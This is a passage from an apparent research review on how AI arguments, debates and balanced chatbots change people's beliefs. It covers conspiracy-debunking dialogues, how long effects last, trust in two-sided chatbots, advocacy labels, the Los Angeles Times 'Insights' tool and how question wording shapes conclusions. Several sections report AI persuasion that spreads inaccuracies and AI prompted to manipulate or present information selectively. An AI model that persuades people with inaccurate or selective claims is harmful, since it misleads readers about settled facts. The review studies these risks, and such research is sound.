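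If people who read the full debate judged settled claims more accurately than people who read nothing, and perceived as much expert agreement, false balance would not be a concern in AI debate. If paired arguments lowered perceived agreement and the full debate did not, rebuttal would be the likely reason, and publishers should avoid printing the two cases without replies. If the single answer with a statement led to equally accurate judgments and higher perceived agreement than the full debate, there would be little reason to stage debates about settled claims for the general public, though debates might still be useful for open ones.

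## How large and how lasting are the changes in belief that AI argument produces?

After one conversation with an AI that argues against a conspiracy theory, believers' confidence in it falls by about 10 to 17 points on a 100-point scale, on average. Estimates of how much of this drop remains after a month or two range from about half to nearly all. Changes in political opinion fade faster. In all of these experiments, a single AI argued for one side. The two main experiments on AI debate, by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, measured people's judgments only during the session, so they don't show whether the gains lasted.

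### A conversation about one conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had been too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address neither. A language model can respond to whatever a particular believer brings up. Many psychologists had thought that people hold conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as certainty or feeling unique, and had expected facts to make little difference.

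They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in five steps:

1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, and their evidence for it, in their own words.
2. The AI condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). People who rated it below 50 left the study.
3. The researchers randomly assigned the others to discuss either their theory or an unrelated subject with the AI.
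4. In the discussions about the theory, the AI knew the participant's reasons and rating, and spent three rounds trying to change their mind. This took about eight minutes.
5. The participant rated the same statement again.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who discussed something else. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Costello and colleagues describe this as a drop of about 20%, which is the fall in the average rating, not the share of people who gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of people ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three-quarters still gave their theory at least an even chance of being true.

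In June 2026 the journal Science warned readers about errors in the study, which it had published. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September. The main analysis now covers 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and the researchers still report a drop in belief of about 20% that remained two months later.

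Evidence beyond that dataset also supports the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, also reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims, with the largest reductions among the firmest believers.

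Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that AI can also counter theories that are just emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when few facts had come out.

### Facts do most of the work

*Just the Facts* describes two further experiments, with 2,193 Americans in total, that changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find what caused these drops. The table shows results from the first, which used a version of GPT-4.

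| Change to the conversation | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| The instructions call the exchange a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| The instructions say the AI will try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

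Only the conversation without evidence was clearly less effective. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. One such claim was that a rod along the top edge of the flag on the Moon held it out.

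In the debate framing, participants debated a single AI that argued against their theory throughout, and nobody else defended the theory, so the result is not evidence about paired arguments. It does suggest that calling the exchange a debate doesn't make people much more stubborn. Even this conclusion is rough, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect.

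The second experiment matters more to a publisher that prints arguments and can't chat with each reader. A conversation with GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, one written message by 11.8 and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the message was about 79% as effective as the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on British political issues. Its 200-word messages changed opinions about 66% to 71% as much as conversations did.

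However, the written message in *Just the Facts* answered the reader's own reasons for believing the theory, which a printed article can't do for everyone. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues surveyed people who believed such theories and asked for the evidence behind each belief. For the "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges a plot to replace white populations, 60% of the claims were each made by only one participant. A fixed pair of arguments would leave many of these claims unanswered, so AI debates that let readers ask questions have an advantage.

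### How much remains after a month or two?

Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in their first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Belief had not changed detectably since the end of the conversation, and the estimated change over two months was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval about −2 to +2). About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up, but if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, three-quarters of its original size.

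AI argument had a less lasting effect on belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, or at least the estimate of its lasting effect was lower. Rabb and colleagues studied these theories with support from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism. They randomly assigned 1,224 believers to one of three conditions: a conversation in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against their theory, a conversation about working from home, or a short statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The conversation about the theory lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the one about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than the short statement.

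About 38 days later, 896 of the participants rated their theory again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect remained, which ADL's *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025) rounds to 50%. But among the people who had discussed their theory, the average rating fell from 82.3 to 67.4 on the day of the discussion and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so about 80% of their drop remained.

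These figures differ mainly because people in the comparison group also became less certain over the month, although nobody had argued with them. When researchers select people who have just given a high rating, some of those ratings are higher than usual for that person, so the next ones tend to be lower (regression to the mean). A publisher who wants to know how much the AI itself changed beliefs should therefore rely more on the lower figure.

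Even the 49% is uncertain. Rabb and colleagues calculated it by relating how far each person had moved after a month to how far that person had moved on the day, rather than by comparing the randomly assigned groups. Somebody whose first rating was unusually high will tend to give lower ratings on both later occasions, with or without the AI, so the calculation can give a figure above zero even if the AI's effect has disappeared. A direct comparison of the groups still found a significant effect on belief in the theories after a month, but none on attitudes to Jews, which had at first improved among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view.

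Changes in political opinion seem to fade faster. Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults how far they agreed with statements of political opinion, then had an AI argue for one side for about nine minutes. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that in the American experiment, about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. About a third of the change in preference remained more than a month later, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*. Lin and colleagues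 found that some effect would have remained even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original view. They used the same kind of calculation as Rabb and colleagues, so the same doubt applies to the size of the remaining effect.

| Experiment | Subject | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theory the person chose | 2 months | Nearly all |
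| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theory | About 38 days | 49% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Over a month | About a third |

One possible explanation for the difference is that a fact about a conspiracy theory can remove a reason for believing it, and that reason doesn't come back by itself. An opinion about a candidate depends partly on values, and people hear new messages every day that could change it, especially during a campaign. If this explanation is right, corrections of settled claims should last longer than changes of mind on value questions. But the experiments also differed in their models, countries and calculations, and the only one to find that nearly all of the effect lasted is the one whose data the researchers had to correct.

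All of these conversations took place under good conditions for persuasion, since participants had agreed to take part and the AI had their attention. In the election experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. At home, people may soon return to friends and websites that support the original belief. *Just the Facts* found that the AI also persuaded people whose friends and family shared their theory, which is some reassurance, but the study measured beliefs only immediately afterwards.

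### Do people get better at judging new claims?

Lasting correction of one belief would be more useful if it also helped people recognise other false claims. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who had discussed one conspiracy theory also lowered their ratings of 15 common ones, by about 3 points on average. This drop is small, and people may have become more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

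Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested whether discussing news with an AI helps people judge it later on their own. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real or AI-generated. They discussed their answers with GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them when they were wrong. After each set of discussions, they judged new items without help. Accuracy was 21% higher with the AI's help, but unaided accuracy on new items fell by 15.3% between the start of the study and the fourth week, mostly because people missed more of the fakes.

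The researchers suggest that people came to depend on the AI. But all 67 participants used it, so the decline could also have come from people tiring of the task or from the later pictures being harder. The participants also judged some items at the start of each session, before the AI had helped them, and their accuracy on these did not change significantly over the month of correction. So the decline may reflect how people judge things just after an AI has been doing the work more than a lasting loss of skill.

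Paired arguments might teach more than this, because the reader has to decide who is right and can see how each side answers the other. The test of related claims by Carro and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because its result was too close to guessing and the new question came straight after the debate, on the same topic. To find out whether debates build a skill, researchers would need to test people on new topics, several weeks later and without AI.

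### Errors can last as well

A method that corrects beliefs for months will also mislead people for months when the AI is wrong. In the COVID-19 sessions, an adviser that argued for the wrong answer led readers to abandon about half of their correct judgments. If such changes last as long as those in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, most of those readers would still be wrong two months later and would have no reason to look the question up again.

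This makes the choice between a debate and a single adviser more important, but doesn't by itself favour either. If changes toward true and false beliefs fade at the same rate, gains and losses shrink by the same proportion, and the adviser still has to be right about 70% of the time to match a debate. That threshold would rise if false beliefs lasted longer than true ones, and fall if they faded faster.

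Hackenburg and colleagues found that the ways of training and instructing models that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, commenting in Nature on the election experiments, warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A publisher that picks whichever version of an article changes the most minds could therefore pick the one with the most errors.

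Most people who read a newspaper article that is later corrected will never see the correction. A publisher that uses AI to change beliefs should be able to contact the same readers again, which is easier with subscribers than with people who arrive from a search engine.

### Would the gains from a debate last?

The one-sided experiments make it likely that some of the gain from a debate would last, because facts seem to drive the size of the change and perhaps its persistence. The experiments can't show how much of the gain would last, because the effects of the two opposing arguments may fade at different rates.

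Take again the invented reader whose belief in a true claim rose from 30% to 41% after seeing both cases. A month later, the result could be any of these:

| Share of the true case's effect left | Share of the false case's effect left | Belief in the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 34% |
| 80% | 40% | 49% |
| 40% | 80% | 26% |

In the last row, the debate appeared to succeed on the day but left the reader worse off than before. A follow-up on the true case alone would not show this.

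There is some evidence that people who see both sides will remember the false case, and some that they will remember the true one. Rani and colleagues cite decades of research on the *continued influence effect*, in which a false claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after they have read a correction. A reader might remember a striking claim from the false side and forget the reply to it. But in later experiments, Costello and colleagues had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories. The case against a theory greatly improved the mock social media posts people wrote about it, while the case for it had little effect on them. If people mostly repeat the true case to others, they may also remember it better.

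A debate could also protect a corrected belief better than a single adviser does, because people who read it have already seen the argument for the false side and the answer to it. Someone who has heard only the true side may change back on meeting a good argument for the false one. A similar method, called *inoculation*, shows people a weakened form of a misleading argument in advance so that they can resist it later. Rani and colleagues describe its results as promising, but note that it requires guessing which misleading tactics people will meet. A debate has the same limitation, and the false case in it is not weakened.

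Only a large follow-up of people who read paired arguments can settle whether the gains in accuracy last. If the gains of seven to ten points faded as much as the political opinions did, about three or four points would be left. Detecting a three-point difference between people who had read a debate and people who had read nothing would take roughly 4,000 people in each group, if each person judged one claim. The researchers could then show everyone a new argument for the false side and ask again, to test whether the corrected beliefs withstand later persuasion.

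## Do people who hold false beliefs trust and use an AI that presents both sides?

People who hold false beliefs say they trust an AI that presents both sides, and in two small studies they trusted it more than other people did. Nobody has shown that such an AI makes their beliefs more accurate, or that they would choose it over an ordinary chatbot.

The strongest practical argument for presenting both sides is that a correction works only on people who read it. Someone who thinks that newspapers and scientists are lying about climate change is unlikely to open an article that promises to debunk climate myths, but might open one that also presents their side. A publisher might therefore accept a weaker correction to reach more of the people who need it. The experiments on AI debate can't test this argument because they paid people to read.

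The argument may also be wrong to assume that people who distrust mainstream sources will distrust an AI that agrees with those sources. *Just the Facts* found that people who believed a conspiracy theory trusted generative AI about as much as people who didn't. The participants had all signed up for an online survey, so the believers among them may be friendlier to technology than most believers. Still, an ordinary chatbot may already reach many people who would ignore a newspaper.

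### Infobot

*Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called Infobot on Americans with strong or weak conspiracy beliefs. Infobot offered eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four led to mainstream stories, and four led to alternative ones that alleged a secret plot or argued against climate alarm. Participants had to open at least four and saw a short summary of each. The summaries came from real news stories and were not written as replies to each other, so Infobot was much simpler than an AI debate.

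The first study compared 84 people who believed in many kinds of conspiracy with 93 who believed in few. The second compared 23 people who believed in conspiracies about climate change with 35 who did not. Everyone rated Infobot's ease of use, usefulness, risks and trustworthiness, as well as their attitude to it and their intention to use something like it again. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

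| Rating | First study: believers | First study: others | Second study: believers | Second study: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.48 | 4.39 | 5.54 | 4.54 |
| Attitude | 5.98 | 4.55 | 6.25 | 5.19 |
| Intention to use | 5.86 | 4.05 | 6.09 | 4.91 |

Dubey and colleagues had expected believers to trust Infobot less. They suggest that believers welcome a source that includes their views because they feel the mainstream media leave those views out.

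This explanation is plausible, but the studies can't confirm it because no participants used a version of Infobot with only mainstream stories. Believers might have liked that version just as much. Believers in the first study were also younger (about half were aged 26 to 40, compared with 17% of the others), and younger people may like chatbots more. All participants read in the instructions that news chatbots present a balanced selection, so some may have been rating that description rather than Infobot itself. The researchers excluded people who opened fewer than four stories, so anyone who gave up before then because they disliked Infobot is missing from the averages.

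Another problem with the first study is that its two groups did not differ detectably in whether they thought people had caused global warming, so many of the "believers" may have had no false belief about climate change for the mainstream stories to correct. The second study fixed this, but its result depends on 23 people.

What people read is a little more informative than what they said. In the first study, 55% of the stories believers opened were mainstream, almost the same as the 57% for everyone else. But believers spent less time on three of the four mainstream stories, averaging 13 seconds on one of them, compared with 30 for the others. They also spent less time on one of the alternative stories, so they may have been less patient in general. In the second study, participants as a whole opened more alternative stories than mainstream ones, but the researchers could not separate believers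 from the others.

Neither study measured beliefs about climate change both before and after people used Infobot, so nobody knows the most important outcome, which is whether the believers' views became more accurate, became less accurate or stayed the same.

### Balanced answers to value questions

A much larger study suggests that people on both sides of a political question can approve of the same answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 value questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. Each participant gave their position on four of these issues, then rated one AI answer about each. The AI was answering questions adapted from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry.

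Five AI models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Stray and colleagues converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the two sides' approval of the balanced answer differed by less than 5%, and each side rated it less than 10% lower than an answer that argued for its own view. When people rated fairness instead of approval, the balanced answer scored at most 2% lower than the answer for their own side.

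This result is better than one might expect, because psychologists have often found that people with strong views see even-handed news coverage as biased against them (the *hostile media effect*).

The researchers propose *maximum equal approval* as a definition of political neutrality. To find the answer that meets it, one first discards every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other answer does at least as well with both sides and better with one. From the answers that remain, one picks the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides. The averages for five of the eight kinds of answer show how this works:

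| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The first step removes Grok's answer because both sides like it less than the balanced answer, although its gap is just as small. Among the other four, no answer is liked more than another by both sides, and the balanced answer has the smallest gap. When the researchers applied the rule to each issue separately, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20.

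Some participants objected strongly to balanced answers, which the averages don't show. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. On cutting police budgets, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute these drops to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Each participant saw only one answer per issue, so the study doesn't show what people would do if they could switch to a chatbot that agreed with them.

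### Approval is not accuracy

Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual questions. For example, they asked about carbon taxes but not about whether the climate is changing. They acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push widely approved answers towards the facts, but they have not tested this.

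There is reason to doubt that people who hold false beliefs trust and use an AI that presents both sides. People who talked with an AI or an elite debater could hardly tell how inaccurate their partner's claims were, and readers can't disapprove of false claims they don't notice.

Maximum equal approval could also select a misleading answer to a settled question. Suppose, with invented figures, that an answer explaining that vaccines don't cause autism gets 0.85 approval from people who accept this and 0.30 from people who don't, while an answer that treats the question as open gets 0.60 from both. Neither answer beats the other with both groups, so the rule picks the second because both groups approve of it equally. Any answer that tells one group it is wrong risks the same result. The rule suits value questions, where a publisher has no correct answer to give up.

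### What happens when people think the AI is biased?

Trust affects how well an AI corrects false beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

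Beforehand, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Others read a general statement that AI systems can be biased, or read nothing.

Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger message, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the stronger one. The general message about bias made no detectable difference.

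People who read the stronger message kept paying attention, wrote more, and argued back more. They were also less willing to use AI this way again, which matters for a publisher that depends on people coming back.

These results give reasons both for and against presenting both sides. An AI's corrections will work less well if people come to see it as belonging to the other party, and an AI that also presents their own side might avoid this. But about 72% of the effect remained despite a message designed to make people distrust the AI, so a single honest adviser can correct many people who suspect it of bias, as long as they stay in the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test whether the same accusation would weaken paired arguments. It might, since a suspicious reader could decide that the company had given their side the weaker case.

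### Would it help to label the AIs as advocates?

A publisher could tell readers that each AI was told to argue for one side. This would be honest, and it might stop readers from concluding that a claim is seriously disputed just because an AI defended it. But it might also lead them to dismiss both arguments.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that AI can make mistakes, that people can prompt it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. Participants then talked with an AI that tried to change their view on housing policy or another political question. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling participants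 which way the AI would argue made no significant further difference. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

Other messages have had much less effect. Disclosing the AI's aim made no clear difference in *Just the Facts*. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a general message that described bias as an accident developers try to correct, and it made no clear difference either. People may react mainly to the idea that somebody is using the AI to manipulate them. The subject may also matter, because Orchinik and Rand tested political attitudes and caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

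For paired arguments, the effect depends on which case the label weakens. Take again the invented reader who gives a true claim a 30% chance and rises to 41% after seeing both cases. If a label can halve the strength of a case, the possible results are:

| What the label weakens | Belief in the true claim afterwards |
|---|---|
| Neither case | 41% |
| Both cases equally | 35% |
| Only the false case | 54% |
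| Only the true case | 25% |

Weakening both cases equally halves the benefit of showing them. The last row is the most worrying because this reader already disagrees with the true case and has a motive to discount it. The people who argued back when told that ChatGPT favoured the other party did something similar. Labelling each AI with a political camp would provoke the same reaction.

No experiment has put such labels on two opposing AIs. Until one does, the safest label is probably a plain description of what the AI was told to do, such as "We told this AI to make the best accurate case against the claim." A publisher that cannot vouch for the accuracy of either case probably should not publish them, though a warning about manipulation would be appropriate if it did.

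### Chatbots that argue against the user

The AI that people trust most may not be the one that changes their minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), Song, Yang and colleagues had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student's chatbot always disagreed, always agreed, or gave one argument for the student's view and one against it.

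| Chatbot | Changed their stance | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always disagreed | 59% | 4.56 |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 5.49 |
| Always agreed | 33% | 5.17 |

A third of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything they said still changed their stance, so much of the change probably had nothing to do with persuasion. The balanced chatbot was the most trusted of the three, but it produced no more change than the agreeing one, so there is no sign that it persuaded anyone.

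The groups had fewer than 30 people each, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. The question participants discussed also has no agreed answer, so the study can't show whether people who changed their minds became more accurate. One observation does favour AI debate. The opposing chatbot always disagreed with the participant, so it switched sides when they did, which made it seem unreliable to some people. Song and colleagues suggest using several chatbots that each keep to one view, as the two sides of a debate do.

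Arguing with an AI may also make people less hostile to their opponents, which could be a benefit even if their factual beliefs don't improve. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans either argued about a political issue with GPT-5.1 or wrote an essay alone. Some defended their own view while the AI opposed it, and others played devil's advocate while the AI defended their real view.

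The researchers measured hostility as the gap between how people rated those who shared their view and those who opposed it. This gap narrowed by about 0.3 standard deviations among people who defended their own view against the AI, more than among those who played devil's advocate. People who defended their own view also moved further towards the other side on the issue. Their results did not differ significantly between an AI that tried to win the debate and one that looked for common ground, so an adversarial format need not make people more hostile.

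The improvement was gone when people returned two weeks later. However, in the second session they answered questions about opponents on a new issue, so some goodwill towards the original opponents may have lasted. Across all conditions, the AI did not clearly reduce hostility more than essay writing did, but only 58 people wrote essays. Readers of a published debate would also watch an argument without taking part. Zhu and colleagues' findings therefore give a publisher little reason to expect that printing paired arguments will calm readers.

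### Is the trust worth its price?

The main objection to balance is that it earns trust by treating a falsehood as a respectable position. Shreya Dubey, who led the Infobot research, accepts much of this. In an interview reported in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026), she warned that the feature that made Infobot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation" if people apply it carelessly. People who hold a false belief may trust such a chatbot because it gives their view equal standing. If so, a publisher that adds a sentence saying which side the evidence supports could lose the trust that balance gained.

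When both sides had to be accurate, the case against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 11 points on its own, and would have lowered it by about 6 points when shown with the case for it. To achieve the same total reduction in belief, a publisher would therefore need about 1.7 times as many believers to read both cases as would read only the case against the theory. It would also need to make up for any harm to readers who were already right, including to their perception of consensus.

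The approval figures fall short of the 70% increase that the publisher would need. Conservatives approved of the balanced answer 6% to 15% more than of the five models' usual answers. Among liberals, it had higher approval than only one of the five. On a settled question, a usual answer would contradict some readers' beliefs, so a fairer comparison may be with an answer that argues against the reader's side. Approval of the balanced answer was about 44% higher than approval of such an answer, though approval is a poor measure of whether people would open an answer.

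Presenting both sides makes more sense for people who would otherwise read no correction, since even a small improvement is better than none. Nobody knows how many such people there are. A news site could find out by randomly offering each visitor either "What the evidence shows about vaccines and autism" or "The case for and against a link between vaccines and autism", recording who opens the article, and later asking all the visitors what they believe, including those who didn't open it. The number of people who would read only a two-sided article may grow if politicians keep accusing AI companies of bias.

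A publisher can also give sceptical readers a fair hearing without giving a false claim equal space. On climate change, it could present both sides of whether to tax carbon, where people's values differ, and state plainly that human activity is warming the planet. It could also acknowledge what sceptics get right, such as that some predictions of disaster have been exaggerated, and answer their actual reasons for doubt. This would not require anyone to argue for something false, but it is an open question whether people who hold the false belief would trust it as much as they trusted Infobot.

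## How do the choice and wording of the question shape what people conclude?

On 3 March 2025, the Los Angeles Times began adding AI-written opposing views to its opinion pieces. Readers who pressed a button marked "Insights" saw a label placing the piece on a scale from left to right, a summary of its argument, and a list of "different views on the topic". In *A letter to readers*, the paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong (2025), wrote that more varied viewpoints would help readers "navigate the issues facing this nation". The paper's journalists did not write the notes or review them before they appeared.

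The next day, the tool added notes to a column by Gustavo Arellano about Anaheim, California, which had thrown four Ku Klux Klan members off its city council a century earlier. Arellano called the Klan a stain on the city's history. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* quotes two of the notes. According to one, local histories sometimes present the 1920s Klan as "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". According to the other, critics felt that dwelling on the Klan distracted from Anaheim's diversity today. A New York Times reporter pointed out the notes, and within hours the Los Angeles Times removed the feature from that column.

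Arellano defended the first note. According to Reilly, in *The LA Times’ new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*, he said the AI "actually got that right" because local people had been playing down the 1920s Klan ever since. He also pointed out that news reports had left out the note's last four words, which make clear that such histories understate the danger. But he called the other notes "wildly out of context", the University of Technology Sydney reports (UTS, 2025). Matt Hamilton, the staff union's vice-chair, said that AI analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would do little to increase trust in the media.

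Soon-Shiong told CNN that he had seen neither the column nor the notes. He called the episode "a good lesson" and admitted that his team could not easily check every note in real time. A month later the tool was still running on other opinion pieces, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. In the same article, managing editor Hector Becerra said that the note had not defended the Klan but that its backwards phrasing had led people to misread it.

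The heading probably misled people as much as the phrasing did. A true sentence about how some people excuse the Klan looks like an excuse when it appears under "different views". A system built to find opposing views has to put something under that heading, whatever the claim. Arellano's column made at least two kinds of claim. One was the settled fact that the Klan was a racist movement, and another was a value judgment about how much a city should dwell on its past. A human editor looking for an opposing view would probably have challenged only the value judgment.

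Little is known about how Insights affected readers. The L.A. Times did not reply when the Associated Press asked how readers were responding, according to Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025). Matt K. Lewis, a columnist who describes himself as a Reagan Republican, thought the counterpoints "very fair", although the tool had labelled him centre-left. Benton (2025), in *There’s another reason the L.A. Times’ AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argues that the political labels make opinion pieces less persuasive because they make it harder for readers to change their minds.

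The *question-setter* is the person or system that decides whether to debate a claim, how to word it, which two positions represent the disagreement, and which sources each side may use. At the Los Angeles Times, software made most of these choices for each article.

### Which claims get a debate

A website could run only fair debates and still mislead people through its choice of topics. The best evidence for this comes from voting advice websites, which ask people whether they agree with each of a list of policy statements and then recommend the party whose answers are closest to theirs.

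Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, tested how much the choice of statements affects which party a voting website recommends. Four political scientists had helped prepare 50 statements for a Belgian website, balancing them across issues and avoiding slanted wording, and the parties had accepted them. A sample of 1,000 Belgians responded to all 50. The researchers then simulated 500,000 versions of the website, each using a random 36 of the statements, and recorded which party each version would recommend to each person.

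The same people with the same opinions got very different advice depending on the version. Across half a million versions, the Christian democratic alliance was the top recommendation for as few as 5% of these people and as many as 32%. The average was 16%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so in roughly two-thirds of versions the alliance would have been the top recommendation for between 12% and 20%. Even that range is wide for an election, and it arose by chance from statements that experts had tried to balance.

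Somebody who wanted to favour a party could change the results much more. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, studied Smartvote, a website that about a fifth of eligible Swiss voters used in 2023. They could raise a party's share of the top recommendations by up to 261% by keeping only the questions that suited it. This requires data on how voters and candidates answer, and the researchers thought such an attack unlikely. Asking nearly the same question twice is simpler, and doubles its weight.

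The comparison is imperfect because readers of debates don't get a calculated recommendation, but a similar bias could build up over many debates. Suppose that supporters of each of two parties commonly hold ten false beliefs, and a website debates eight of one party's and two of the other's. Readers who judge all ten debates correctly may still conclude that one party's supporters are wrong four times as often as the other's. Checking the debates individually wouldn't reveal the cause.

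### One body of evidence under two questions

A question's wording determines which facts count as an answer. The table shows how four facts about vaccines bear on two questions that a publisher might think are interchangeable.

| Fact | "Are vaccines safe?" | "Do vaccines have serious side effects?" |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly one dose in a million causes a severe allergic reaction | Weak support for "no" | Enough to establish "yes" |
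| Some COVID-19 vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men | Weak support for "no" | Enough to establish "yes" |
| Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism | Support for "yes" | Rules out one alleged side effect only |
| Routine vaccines prevent far more serious illness than they cause | Strong support for "yes" | Beside the point |

In the first debate, the AI defending vaccines can use all four facts. It can say that the known harms are rare and that doctors call a medicine safe when its benefits clearly outweigh its risks. Its opponent can truthfully describe the allergic reactions and the heart inflammation, but has to argue that nothing with such effects is safe, a standard that most readers will see also rules out aspirin.

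In the second debate, the critic of vaccines is right that serious side effects exist, and one confirmed example is enough to show it. The AI defending vaccines cannot deny this without saying something false. It can say that serious side effects are rare, which its opponent can accept, or point out that vaccines save lives, which its opponent can fairly call a change of subject. An accuracy rule helps the true side in debates about conspiracy theories, but here it would leave the defender of vaccines with almost nothing to say.

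Someone who answers "yes" after the second debate is correct, and a researcher measuring accuracy would count that as a success. But the same person may now be less willing to vaccinate a child, because they heard a lot about the harms and little about the diseases. A debate can therefore improve people's accuracy on the question as worded while leaving them worse informed about the decision that led them to read it.

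No experiment has compared these two debates, but Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary of the results, covering only the benefits or only the harms.

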